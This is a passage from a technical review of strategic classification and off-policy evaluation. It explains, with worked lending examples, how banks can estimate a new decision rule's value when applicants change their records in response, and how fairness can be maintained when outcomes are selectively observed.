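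Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't prove that robust retraining converges. The worst-case loss can lack the smoothness needed for convergence, so the model might keep changing within the allowed distance. The theorem also assumes unlimited data in each round. It bounds the distance to a stable model, and Valdrighi and colleagues acknowledge that a stable model can be far from optimal.

### Fairness over many rounds

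A decision maker that retrains may also want to treat two groups equally in every round, but selective labels can hide its failures to do so. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies this problem in a setting where each decision changes an applicant's later covariates.

Equality of opportunity, one standard of fairness, requires that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in both groups. Suppose each group has 100 such people, and the bank accepts 90 from one and 40 from the other. The true gap is 50 percentage points. But if the bank checks only the applicants it accepted, it will find that 100% of those who would repay in each group received a loan. The measured gap is zero whatever the bank does, so an algorithm can't use it to reduce the true gap.

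Predicting the missing outcomes helps, but adds its own error. For the gap between the groups' repayment rates, Valdrighi and colleagues show that

$$\text{measured gap} = \text{true gap} + r_1 e_1 - r_0 e_0$$

where $r_i$ is the share of group $i$ that the bank rejects and $e_i$ is the average amount by which it overestimates repayment among those it rejects. Suppose it overestimates by 10 points in both groups, but rejects 60% of group 1 and 20% of group 0. The error is $0.06 - 0.02 = 0.04$, so a true gap of −4 points looks like perfect equality. A predictor that is equally wrong about both groups can hide a disparity because the bank relies on it more for the group it rejects more often.

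The true gap stays below a limit if the measured gap and this error are each below half the limit. The bank can't measure the error directly, so the researchers bound it by weighting outcomes from everyone accepted under any earlier policy. The bound is tighter when accepted and rejected applicants are alike. Their algorithm, SELLF, therefore penalizes policies that separate the two groups sharply, which leads it to accept more applicants whose outcomes are uncertain.

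They tested it in three simulations. In the lending simulation, a credit score from 1 to 10 rose by one after a repayment and fell by one after a default. The bail simulation used the COMPAS data, and the school simulation used data from ENEM, a Brazilian national exam. Each decision maker started with 1,000 units of resources. The target was a gap of at most 0.05, but the simulations used different standards of fairness, so the gaps are comparable only within a column.

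| Method | Lending: gap | Lending: resources | Bail: gap | Bail: resources | School: gap | School: resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores fairness | 0.38 | 1,625 | 0.09 | 999 | 0.15 | 1,220 |
| Measures fairness among the accepted (POCAR) | 0.37 | 1,627 | 0.06 | 839 | 0.14 | 1,203 |
| POCAR with all outcomes known | 0.05 | 1,157 | 0.08 | 920 | 0.12 | 1,069 |
| SELLF | 0.03 | 1,246 | 0.05 | 991 | 0.12 | 1,132 |

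In lending, the algorithm that measured fairness among accepted applicants was about as unfair as the one that ignored fairness. SELLF nearly removed the gap, but its profit was 246 units instead of 625. No method reached the target in the school simulation, where students' chances of passing depended heavily on their starting positions. In the bail simulation, the version of POCAR that knew all outcomes had a larger gap than the version that didn't, so its results aren't an upper limit on performance.

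SELLF relies on overlap between the applicants it rejects and those whom earlier policies accepted. In a test where applicants who would otherwise have had less than a 25% chance of acceptance were always rejected, SELLF still met the target in lending and bail, with gaps of 0.05 and 0.02, but its gap in the school simulation rose to 0.14.

### Learning from strategic applicants one at a time

Retraining adjusts to the last population, but a decision maker that knows how far applicants can change their features can plan for their response. *Strategic Apple Tasting* (Harris, Podimata and Wu, 2023) combines this idea with one-sided feedback, where the decision maker sees outcomes only for the applicants it accepts.

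Each applicant in their model can move their covariates by at most $\delta$, and does so only if it gets them accepted. The decision maker's payoff depends on the baseline covariates, so every change is gaming. The decision maker can offset the gaming by raising its cutoff, as with the program that Bong studied. If applicants with a baseline of at least 1 are worth accepting and $\delta = 0.4$, a cutoff of 1.4 accepts exactly those applicants, but those between 1 and 1.4 have to make an effort that benefits nobody.

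The decision maker doesn't know in advance who is worth accepting, so it has to learn the relation between covariates and payoffs. If the cutoff is 1.4, an applicant who reports exactly 1.4 might have started anywhere from 1 to 1.4, but one who reports 1.6 had no reason to change it, so 1.6 is their original value. Harris and colleagues therefore estimate the relation only from applicants strictly above the cutoff. They show that if a constant fraction of accepted applicants have changed their covariates, ordinary regression on all accepted applicants stays wrong however much data it has.

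This algorithm accepts a few applicants purely to learn at the start, and none after that. It avoids getting stuck because payoffs are linear and applicants' baselines are assumed to vary in every direction, so some people above any cutoff provide information about each covariate.

The guarantee concerns regret, the total payoff the decision maker loses compared with a benchmark. Here the benchmark is demanding: the best rule it could have used if everyone had reported their baselines. With $d$ covariates and $T$ applicants, a combined algorithm has expected regret of order

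$$\min\left\{\frac{d^{5/2}}{(1-\delta)^{d/2}}\sqrt{T},\;\; d\,T^{2/3}\right\}$$

up to logarithmic factors. Both terms grow more slowly than $T$, so the average loss per applicant falls toward zero. The first grows more slowly but can start out enormous, because few applicants are far enough above the cutoff to provide clean data when there are many covariates. With $d = 10$ and $\delta = 0.5$, on a scale where baselines have length 1, the first term is smaller only after about $10^{18}$ applicants, ignoring constants.

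A real lender would therefore depend on the second term, which comes from accepting everyone for a while and then fixing a rule. Nobody has a reason to game a rule that accepts everyone, so the early data are free of gaming. With 10 covariates and a million applicants, the second term is 100,000, or 0.1 units per applicant, again ignoring constants. The bound still allows large losses during the early period, when the lender accepts even very bad risks.

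Harris and colleagues also consider applicants who arrive in the worst possible order, as might happen if a recession changed who applied. The regret is then of order $T^{(d+1)/(d+2)}$, or about 316,000 with 10 covariates and a million applicants. The computing time of the algorithm for this case grows exponentially with the number of covariates.

Zhao, Mao and Liang (2025), in *Online Strategic Classification With Noise and Partial Feedback*, study yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a borrower repays. They assume that a straight boundary separates applicants who are more likely than not to repay from the rest, and that the randomness in outcomes can vary between applicants but stays below a fixed limit. Their rules converge to the best rule one could choose knowing the true distribution, and the regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$, up to constants and logarithmic factors. This guarantee is stronger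 than convergence to a stable model, but it requires assuming much more about how applicants respond.

The assumption of pure gaming matters most in settings like admissions. If studying actually prepared applicants for college, a cutoff of 1 would lead an applicant with a baseline of 0.9 to study and become good enough to admit. Under the shifted cutoff of 1.4, that applicant could reach only 1.3, so they would give up and the college would never see how they would have performed.

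## Evaluating a new rule before it is used

With retraining and online learning, a decision maker learns what a rule does only after trying it on real applicants. Off-policy evaluation uses data collected under an old rule to estimate how a new one would perform. The usual methods correct for differences in whom the two rules accept. But if applicants would change their covariates in response to the new rule, these methods are wrong to average over the population observed under the old one.

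### Estimates for a fixed population

*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) describes two standard approaches. The direct method fits a model to predict the outcome of each decision for each kind of applicant, then averages the predictions over the decisions the new rule would make. Its estimate is only as good as the model. Inverse propensity weighting doesn't need a model of outcomes, but it becomes imprecise when the new rule differs a lot from the rule that made the past decisions.

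The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's predictions and uses weighting to correct their errors:

$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \left[\hat\mu(x_i, \pi) + \frac{\pi(w_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(w_i \mid x_i)}\,\big(y_i - \hat\mu(w_i, x_i)\big)\right]$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the old rule, $\pi(w \mid x)$ is the chance that the new rule makes decision $w$, $\hat\mu(w, x)$ is the predicted outcome of that decision, and $\hat\mu(x, \pi)$ is the average prediction over the new rule's decisions.

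Suppose a bank lent to 80% of its 500 high-score applicants and 20% of its 500 low-score ones. High-score loans earned an average of 0.2 units and low-score loans lost 0.1. The bank's model is right about the high-score loans but predicts a loss of only 0.05 on the low-score ones. For a rule that lends to everyone, the direct method gives 100 − 25 = 75 units. The 100 low-score loans did worse than predicted by an average of 0.05, and each counts five times because the bank lent to one in five low-score applicants. The correction is therefore −25, which brings the estimate to the correct value of 50. If instead the model were right and the weights wrong, the model's errors would average zero, so the correction would too.

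All of this assumes that applicants come from the same distribution whichever rule is in force. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for External Validity under a Covariate Shift* (Kato, Uehara and Yasui, 2020) allows the population to differ, as when a bank expands to another city. Its method weights the old records by how much more or less common each kind of person is in the new population. But this requires data on the new population's covariates, which nobody has before applicants have responded to the new rule.

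Bong shows that, under pure gaming, the error equals the total benefit of acceptance, positive or negative, to people whom the rule would reject on their original records but who would find it worthwhile to alter them. Suppose there are 100 such people, and acceptance would help 60 of them by 1 unit each and harm the other 40 by 2 units each. An evaluator who ignores their response overestimates the rule's value by 20 units. If the harm were 1 unit each, the evaluator would underestimate the rule's value by 20 units.

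### Giving rejected applicants a list of options

In their 2026 paper on off-policy evaluation, Vo and colleagues propose a way for a bank to learn how applicants respond:

1. The bank adopts a rule that gives each kind of applicant a chance of acceptance, but doesn't publish it.
2. An applicant applies with their original covariates, and the bank accepts or refuses them.
3. If the bank refuses, it recommends at least two possible changes, such as paying off some debt or saving more, and states the chance of acceptance after each.
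4. The applicant makes one of these changes and reapplies, or leaves things as they are.
5. The bank decides on any new application and later records its profit.

Vo and colleagues call this local disclosure. It gives the bank each applicant's original and final records. Under global disclosure, the bank publishes the whole rule and sees applicants only after they have responded, so it can't tell apart people who reached the same record from different starting points, even though a new rule might affect them differently.

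Publishing the rule also leaves applicants to work out their own best response, which many do badly. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, asked 100 people to advise a relative on how to spend 10 hours preparing a college application. Each participant saw the weights that an AI system gave to items such as the résumé and cover letter. Of the 52 participants shown similar weights, 35 found a best allocation, compared with 6 of the 48 shown unequal weights. Most of the other 42 in the unequal-weights group spent too little time on the most important item.

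Personalized explanations can mislead people too. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* tested LIME, which approximates a complex model with a simple formula around each person's data. In a simulation with 100 people, 95% of those who relied on LIME's formulas ended up worse off. A recommendation that states the result of following it avoids this problem, because the applicant can compare the gain with the effort directly.

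### The four factors of a rule's value

Write $b$ for an applicant's original covariates, $w_0$ for the first decision, $x$ for the final covariates and $w$ for the final decision. Vo and colleagues split the average outcome under a rule $\pi$ into four factors:

$$V(\pi) = \sum_{b,\,w_0,\,x,\,w} E[Y \mid w, x]\;\, p_\pi(w \mid x, w_0, b)\;\, p_\pi(x \mid w_0, b)\;\, p_\pi(w_0, b)$$

| Factor | Meaning | How the bank obtains it |
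|---|---|---|
| $E[Y \mid w, x]$ | average profit from a decision, given the final covariates | past profits |
| $p_\pi(w \mid x, w_0, b)$ | chance of the final decision | the new rule |
| $p_\pi(x \mid w_0, b)$ | chance that the applicant ends up with covariates $x$ | a model of responses |
| $p_\pi(w_0, b)$ | how common each starting point and first decision are | first applications and the new rule |

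The strategic covariate shift is $p_\pi(x \mid w_0, b)$. People the bank accepts at once have no reason to change anything, so the shift is simple for them. For the others, it depends on the recommendations and on how much effort each applicant is willing to make.

Vo and colleagues assume that a refused applicant chooses the option with the highest value of

$$\pi(x) - \alpha\, d(x, b)$$

where $d$ measures how demanding a change is and $\alpha$ is the applicant's cost sensitivity. The bank knows $d$, which is the same for everyone, but not anyone's $\alpha$. It must recommend changes at different distances from the applicant's starting point. Two options can then tie only at one exact value of $\alpha$, so the bank doesn't need to know how applicants break ties.

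### What choices reveal about costs

For example, a bank might refuse applicants whose original covariates gave them a 0.2 chance of a loan, then recommend either a change at distance 1 that would raise the chance to 0.5 or one at distance 2 that would raise it to 0.7. An applicant with cost sensitivity $\alpha$ values these changes at $0.5 - \alpha$ and $0.7 - 2\alpha$, and making no change at 0.2. Applicants with $\alpha$ below 0.2 therefore make the larger change, those between 0.2 and 0.3 make the smaller one, and those above 0.3 make neither.

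Now suppose a new rule lowers the chance after the smaller change to 0.4. The smaller change is now worth making only for people with a sensitivity below 0.2, and they prefer the larger one. The larger change is better than making no change for anyone with a sensitivity below 0.25, so they all make it and everyone else makes no change. Some people who used to make the smaller change therefore make the larger one, and the rest make none.

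To predict the result, the bank must know how many people have a sensitivity below 0.25. Suppose 1,000 people with these covariates applied under the old rule. The bank accepted 200 at once and refused 800, of whom 240 made the larger change, 240 made the smaller one and 320 made no change. So 30% of the refused applicants have a sensitivity below 0.2, and 60% have one below 0.3. Vo and colleagues assume that $\alpha$ has a log-normal distribution, meaning its logarithm is normally distributed. Only one log-normal curve passes through both points. It has a median of 0.26 and puts 46% of the refused applicants below 0.25, so the bank should expect 369 of the 800 to make the larger change.

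This can reverse the bank's decision. Suppose a loan loses 5 units on average if the applicant changed nothing, earns 5 if they made the smaller change, and earns 10 if they made the larger one.

| | Loans after no change | Loans after the smaller change | Loans after the larger change | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule | 200 | 120 | 168 | 1,280 |
| New rule, ignoring new responses | 200 | 96 | 168 | 1,160 |
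| New rule, predicting new responses | 200 | 0 | 258 | 1,580 |

An evaluator who keeps everyone's final covariates as they were would reject the new rule, although it would raise profit by about 300 units.

But the prediction depends heavily on the log-normal curve. Without it, the bank can infer from the choices only that between 30% and 60% of people have a sensitivity below 0.25. Profit under the new rule could then be anywhere from 680 to 2,360 units, so the bank couldn't tell whether the rule is an improvement. The bank could find out by leaving the smaller change off some applicants' lists at random. Those applicants would make the larger change exactly when their sensitivity is below 0.25.

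With many starting points and lists, the bank estimates the distribution by maximum likelihood. Each choice places an applicant's sensitivity between a lower limit $l_i$ and an upper limit $u_i$, and the bank picks the parameters that make the observed choices most probable:

$$\max_{\beta,\,\beta_0,\,\sigma}\; \sum_i \ln\big[F(u_i \mid b_i) - F(l_i \mid b_i)\big], \qquad \ln\alpha \mid b \sim N\big(\beta^\top\phi(b) + \beta_0,\ \sigma^2\big)$$

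Here $F$ is the cumulative distribution of $\alpha$, and $\phi(b)$ is a list of features computed from the original covariates. Typical sensitivity can therefore vary with an applicant's original covariates, but $\sigma$, the spread on the logarithmic scale, is the same for all applicants.

Vo and colleagues prove that these estimates converge to the true values as the number of records grows, provided that the set of possible covariates is finite and the data are varied enough. With two features, for instance, the bank needs at least three suitable starting points to separate their effects from the constant $\beta_0$. At each starting point, the records must contain two different upper limits with no lower limit, such as "below 0.2" and "below 0.25". Each list provides only one such limit, so the bank must vary its lists for people with the same covariates for the proof to apply. This is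 more than the log-normal curve needs, since a single list supplied both points in the example.

A hard cutoff would reveal less because every recommended change would lead to either certain acceptance or certain refusal. Anyone willing to change would choose the nearest acceptable option, so one list of recommendations would only separate applicants who changed from those who didn't.

### The strategy-robust doubly robust estimator

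Vo and colleagues then add the predicted responses to the doubly robust estimator:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{SDR}}(\pi) = \sum_{b,\,w_0,\,x,\,w}\hat\mu(w, x)\,\hat p_\pi(w, x, w_0, b) \;+\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \big(y_i - \hat\mu(w_i, x_i)\big)\,\frac{\hat p_\pi(w_i, x_i, w_{0i} \mid b_i)}{\hat p_{\pi_0}(w_i, x_i, w_{0i} \mid b_i)}$$

The first sum averages predicted profits over the population that the new rule would produce. The second uses $m$ recorded cases to correct the predictions, and its weights account for responses as well as decisions. In the example, 30% of refused applicants made the larger change under the old rule and 46% would do so under the new one, so the record of each applicant who made it has a weight of about 1.54. The 168 loans to these people therefore count as the 258 that the bank should expect under the new rule. People who made the smaller change get a weight of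 zero, because nobody would make it under the new rule.

The estimate is consistent, meaning that it converges to the rule's true value as the data grow, if the model of responses is consistent and at least one of two further conditions holds:

- The outcome model $\hat\mu$ is consistent.
- There is overlap, so every combination of decisions and final covariates that can follow a given starting point under the new rule could also occur under the old one.

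(The proof also assumes that the bank estimates the separate parts from separate data.)

"Doubly robust" therefore refers to errors in predicted profits and to missing overlap. The method doesn't protect the bank against a wrong model of how applicants respond, because both sums use that model. If the bank believed that 60% of refused applicants would make the larger change when only 46% would, collecting more records without changing that belief wouldn't correct the error.

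The protection against missing overlap is also limited. If the old rule never accepted people with certain covariates, the outcome model has to extrapolate to them, and it can be consistent only if its formula has the right shape for those people. Even then, the bank can't judge from consistency alone how far off an estimate from 5,000 records might be.

### Simulated applicants

Vo and colleagues tested the estimator on synthetic samples of 1,000 to 11,000 applicants, each with two covariates between −10 and 10. Each refused applicant received three recommendations. They repeated the test 30 times at each sample size, and the estimates of the cost distribution and of the new rule's value both approached the truth as the sample grew.

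The researchers also ran tests designed to make each part of the estimator fail. In one test, overlap was very weak. Under the old rule, an applicant whose covariates summed to −2 had about a 1 in 3,000 chance of acceptance, compared with 1 in 21 under the new rule. Weighting alone failed, but the full estimator still converged because its outcome model had the right form. In another test, they gave the outcome model the wrong form. The direct method failed, but the full estimator converged with the help of its weights.

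For a more realistic test, they used the German Credit dataset of 1,000 loan applicants. They kept 18 features, eight of which applicants could change, and used a generative model to create 200,000 more records. The bank recommended three changes to each refused applicant, chosen to give a high chance of acceptance relative to their distance from the applicant's current features. With samples of up to 190,000, the results were similar to those on the synthetic data.

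Both tests included a baseline that used the same estimator with the wrong cost parameters. In the German Credit test, it assumed a median sensitivity of 1.22 for an applicant with average covariates, when the true value was 1.65, and too little variation between applicants. Its estimates of the rule's value didn't converge to the truth, so errors about costs matter. But the baseline still modeled applicants' responses, so the tests don't measure how much a bank would gain by modeling responses instead of ignoring them.

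The researchers simulated all the responses and profits, including those in the German Credit test. Simulated applicants chose among the recommendations exactly as the model assumes, with log-normal cost sensitivities. The tests therefore support the mathematics but provide no evidence about how real borrowers behave.

One experiment relaxed the assumption about behavior by including 1,000 "irrational" applicants, who might move to a random point instead of staying put if they found no recommendation worthwhile. The resulting error shrank toward zero as the researchers added data, but the number of irrational applicants was fixed, so their share of the total shrank too. If a tenth of a bank's applicants always behaved this way, collecting more records wouldn't eliminate the error.

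The bank can at least recognize these people, because their final covariates match neither their original ones nor any recommendation. Vo and colleagues drop them when estimating costs, which introduces selection bias because people who reject every recommendation tend to have high cost sensitivities. If half of the 320 applicants who did not move in the lending example had instead moved to covariates the bank had not recommended, and the bank dropped them, it would estimate that 59% of refused applicants were below 0.25, instead of 46%.

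### Whether real applicants fit the model

Vo and colleagues argue that applicants will keep to the list because other changes might take effort and bring no benefit. A bank can also ask applicants about their preferences and tailor its recommendations accordingly. But people can draw their own conclusions from a list. Someone who learns that paying off 5,000 dollars would raise their chance from 0.2 to 0.5 may reasonably guess that 4,000 dollars would help too.

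The model is also inconsistent about applicants who change nothing. Applicants compare each recommendation with their original 0.2 chance, but those who change nothing remain refused, so their actual chance is zero. If applicants understood this, those with a sensitivity of up to 0.5, rather than 0.3, would make the smaller change under the old rule. The estimates from the same records would then be that 43% would make the larger change under the new rule, 10% the smaller one and 47% neither. The original comparison makes sense if applicants can resubmit the same application for a fresh decision, but the model would then have to include that decision.

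Using a single number for an applicant's cost sensitivity is another simplification. One applicant may have money to pay off debt but no time for a second job, while another has time but no money. Vo and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest separate sensitivities for different features, although these would make the responses much harder to estimate. They justify the log-normal distribution by supposing that many influences, such as spare time and tolerance for risk, multiply together. This makes the distribution plausible, but a bank would still need to test its predictions on lists it hadn't used for estimation.

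The bank must also know how demanding each change is. Machine learning researchers often measure this by the number or size of the changes, but Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) note in *Beyond Proxy Metrics* that explanations chosen by such measures often fail to persuade people to follow the advice. If the bank misjudges how demanding the changes are, it will mistake a dislike of one change for a general reluctance to make any effort.

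Local disclosure also depends on the first application showing the applicant's original covariates. If applicants share their recommendations online, later applicants may make the recommended changes before they first apply. Bank staff can also alter the records. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020), in *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, studied almost a quarter of a million retail loan applications and found that loan officers with incentives based on lending volume significantly manipulated credit ratings, even where the ratings used only hard information. A bank with this problem could mistake records its employees altered for applicants' original covariates.

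### Hidden causes and missing outcomes

Even a perfect model of how applicants respond can give the wrong earnings for a new rule if applicants who respond differently also repay differently. The lending model excludes this possibility, but people who readily pay off debt may also be more reliable borrowers. Suppose that loans after the larger change earn 10 units for people with a sensitivity below 0.2, but only 5 for those between 0.2 and 0.25. The new rule would then earn about 1,130 units instead of 1,580, which is less than the old rule's 1,280. The old records wouldn't show this, because everyone who made the larger change under the old rule had a sensitivity below 0.2.

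Vo and colleagues suggest that what the bank infers about each applicant's sensitivity might help correct for such hidden differences, but they haven't developed this extension. It would also need to handle cases like this one, where the old rule never led people between 0.2 and 0.25 to make the larger change.

The bank has a profit figure even for applicants it refuses, since a refusal earns nothing, or a processing fee as in the simulations. A college could similarly count how far each admitted student's GPA is above or below 3.0, and zero for everyone else. It would still have to learn from the students it admitted how those with given scores perform, which requires overlap or a good outcome model.

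The approach is harder to apply when a decision maker cares what happens to the people it turns away. A clinic that doesn't test a patient may learn that the patient was ill only if the patient comes back, and sicker patients are probably more likely to do so. In *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data*, Wang et al. (2025) show that estimates of a rule's value can be biased when outcomes are missing for reasons related to the outcomes themselves. They propose a weighting method to correct the bias but acknowledge that assumptions about why the data are missing are difficult to justify. The clinic would need to know how illness affects an untested patient's chance of returning, but it has outcomes only for those who returned.
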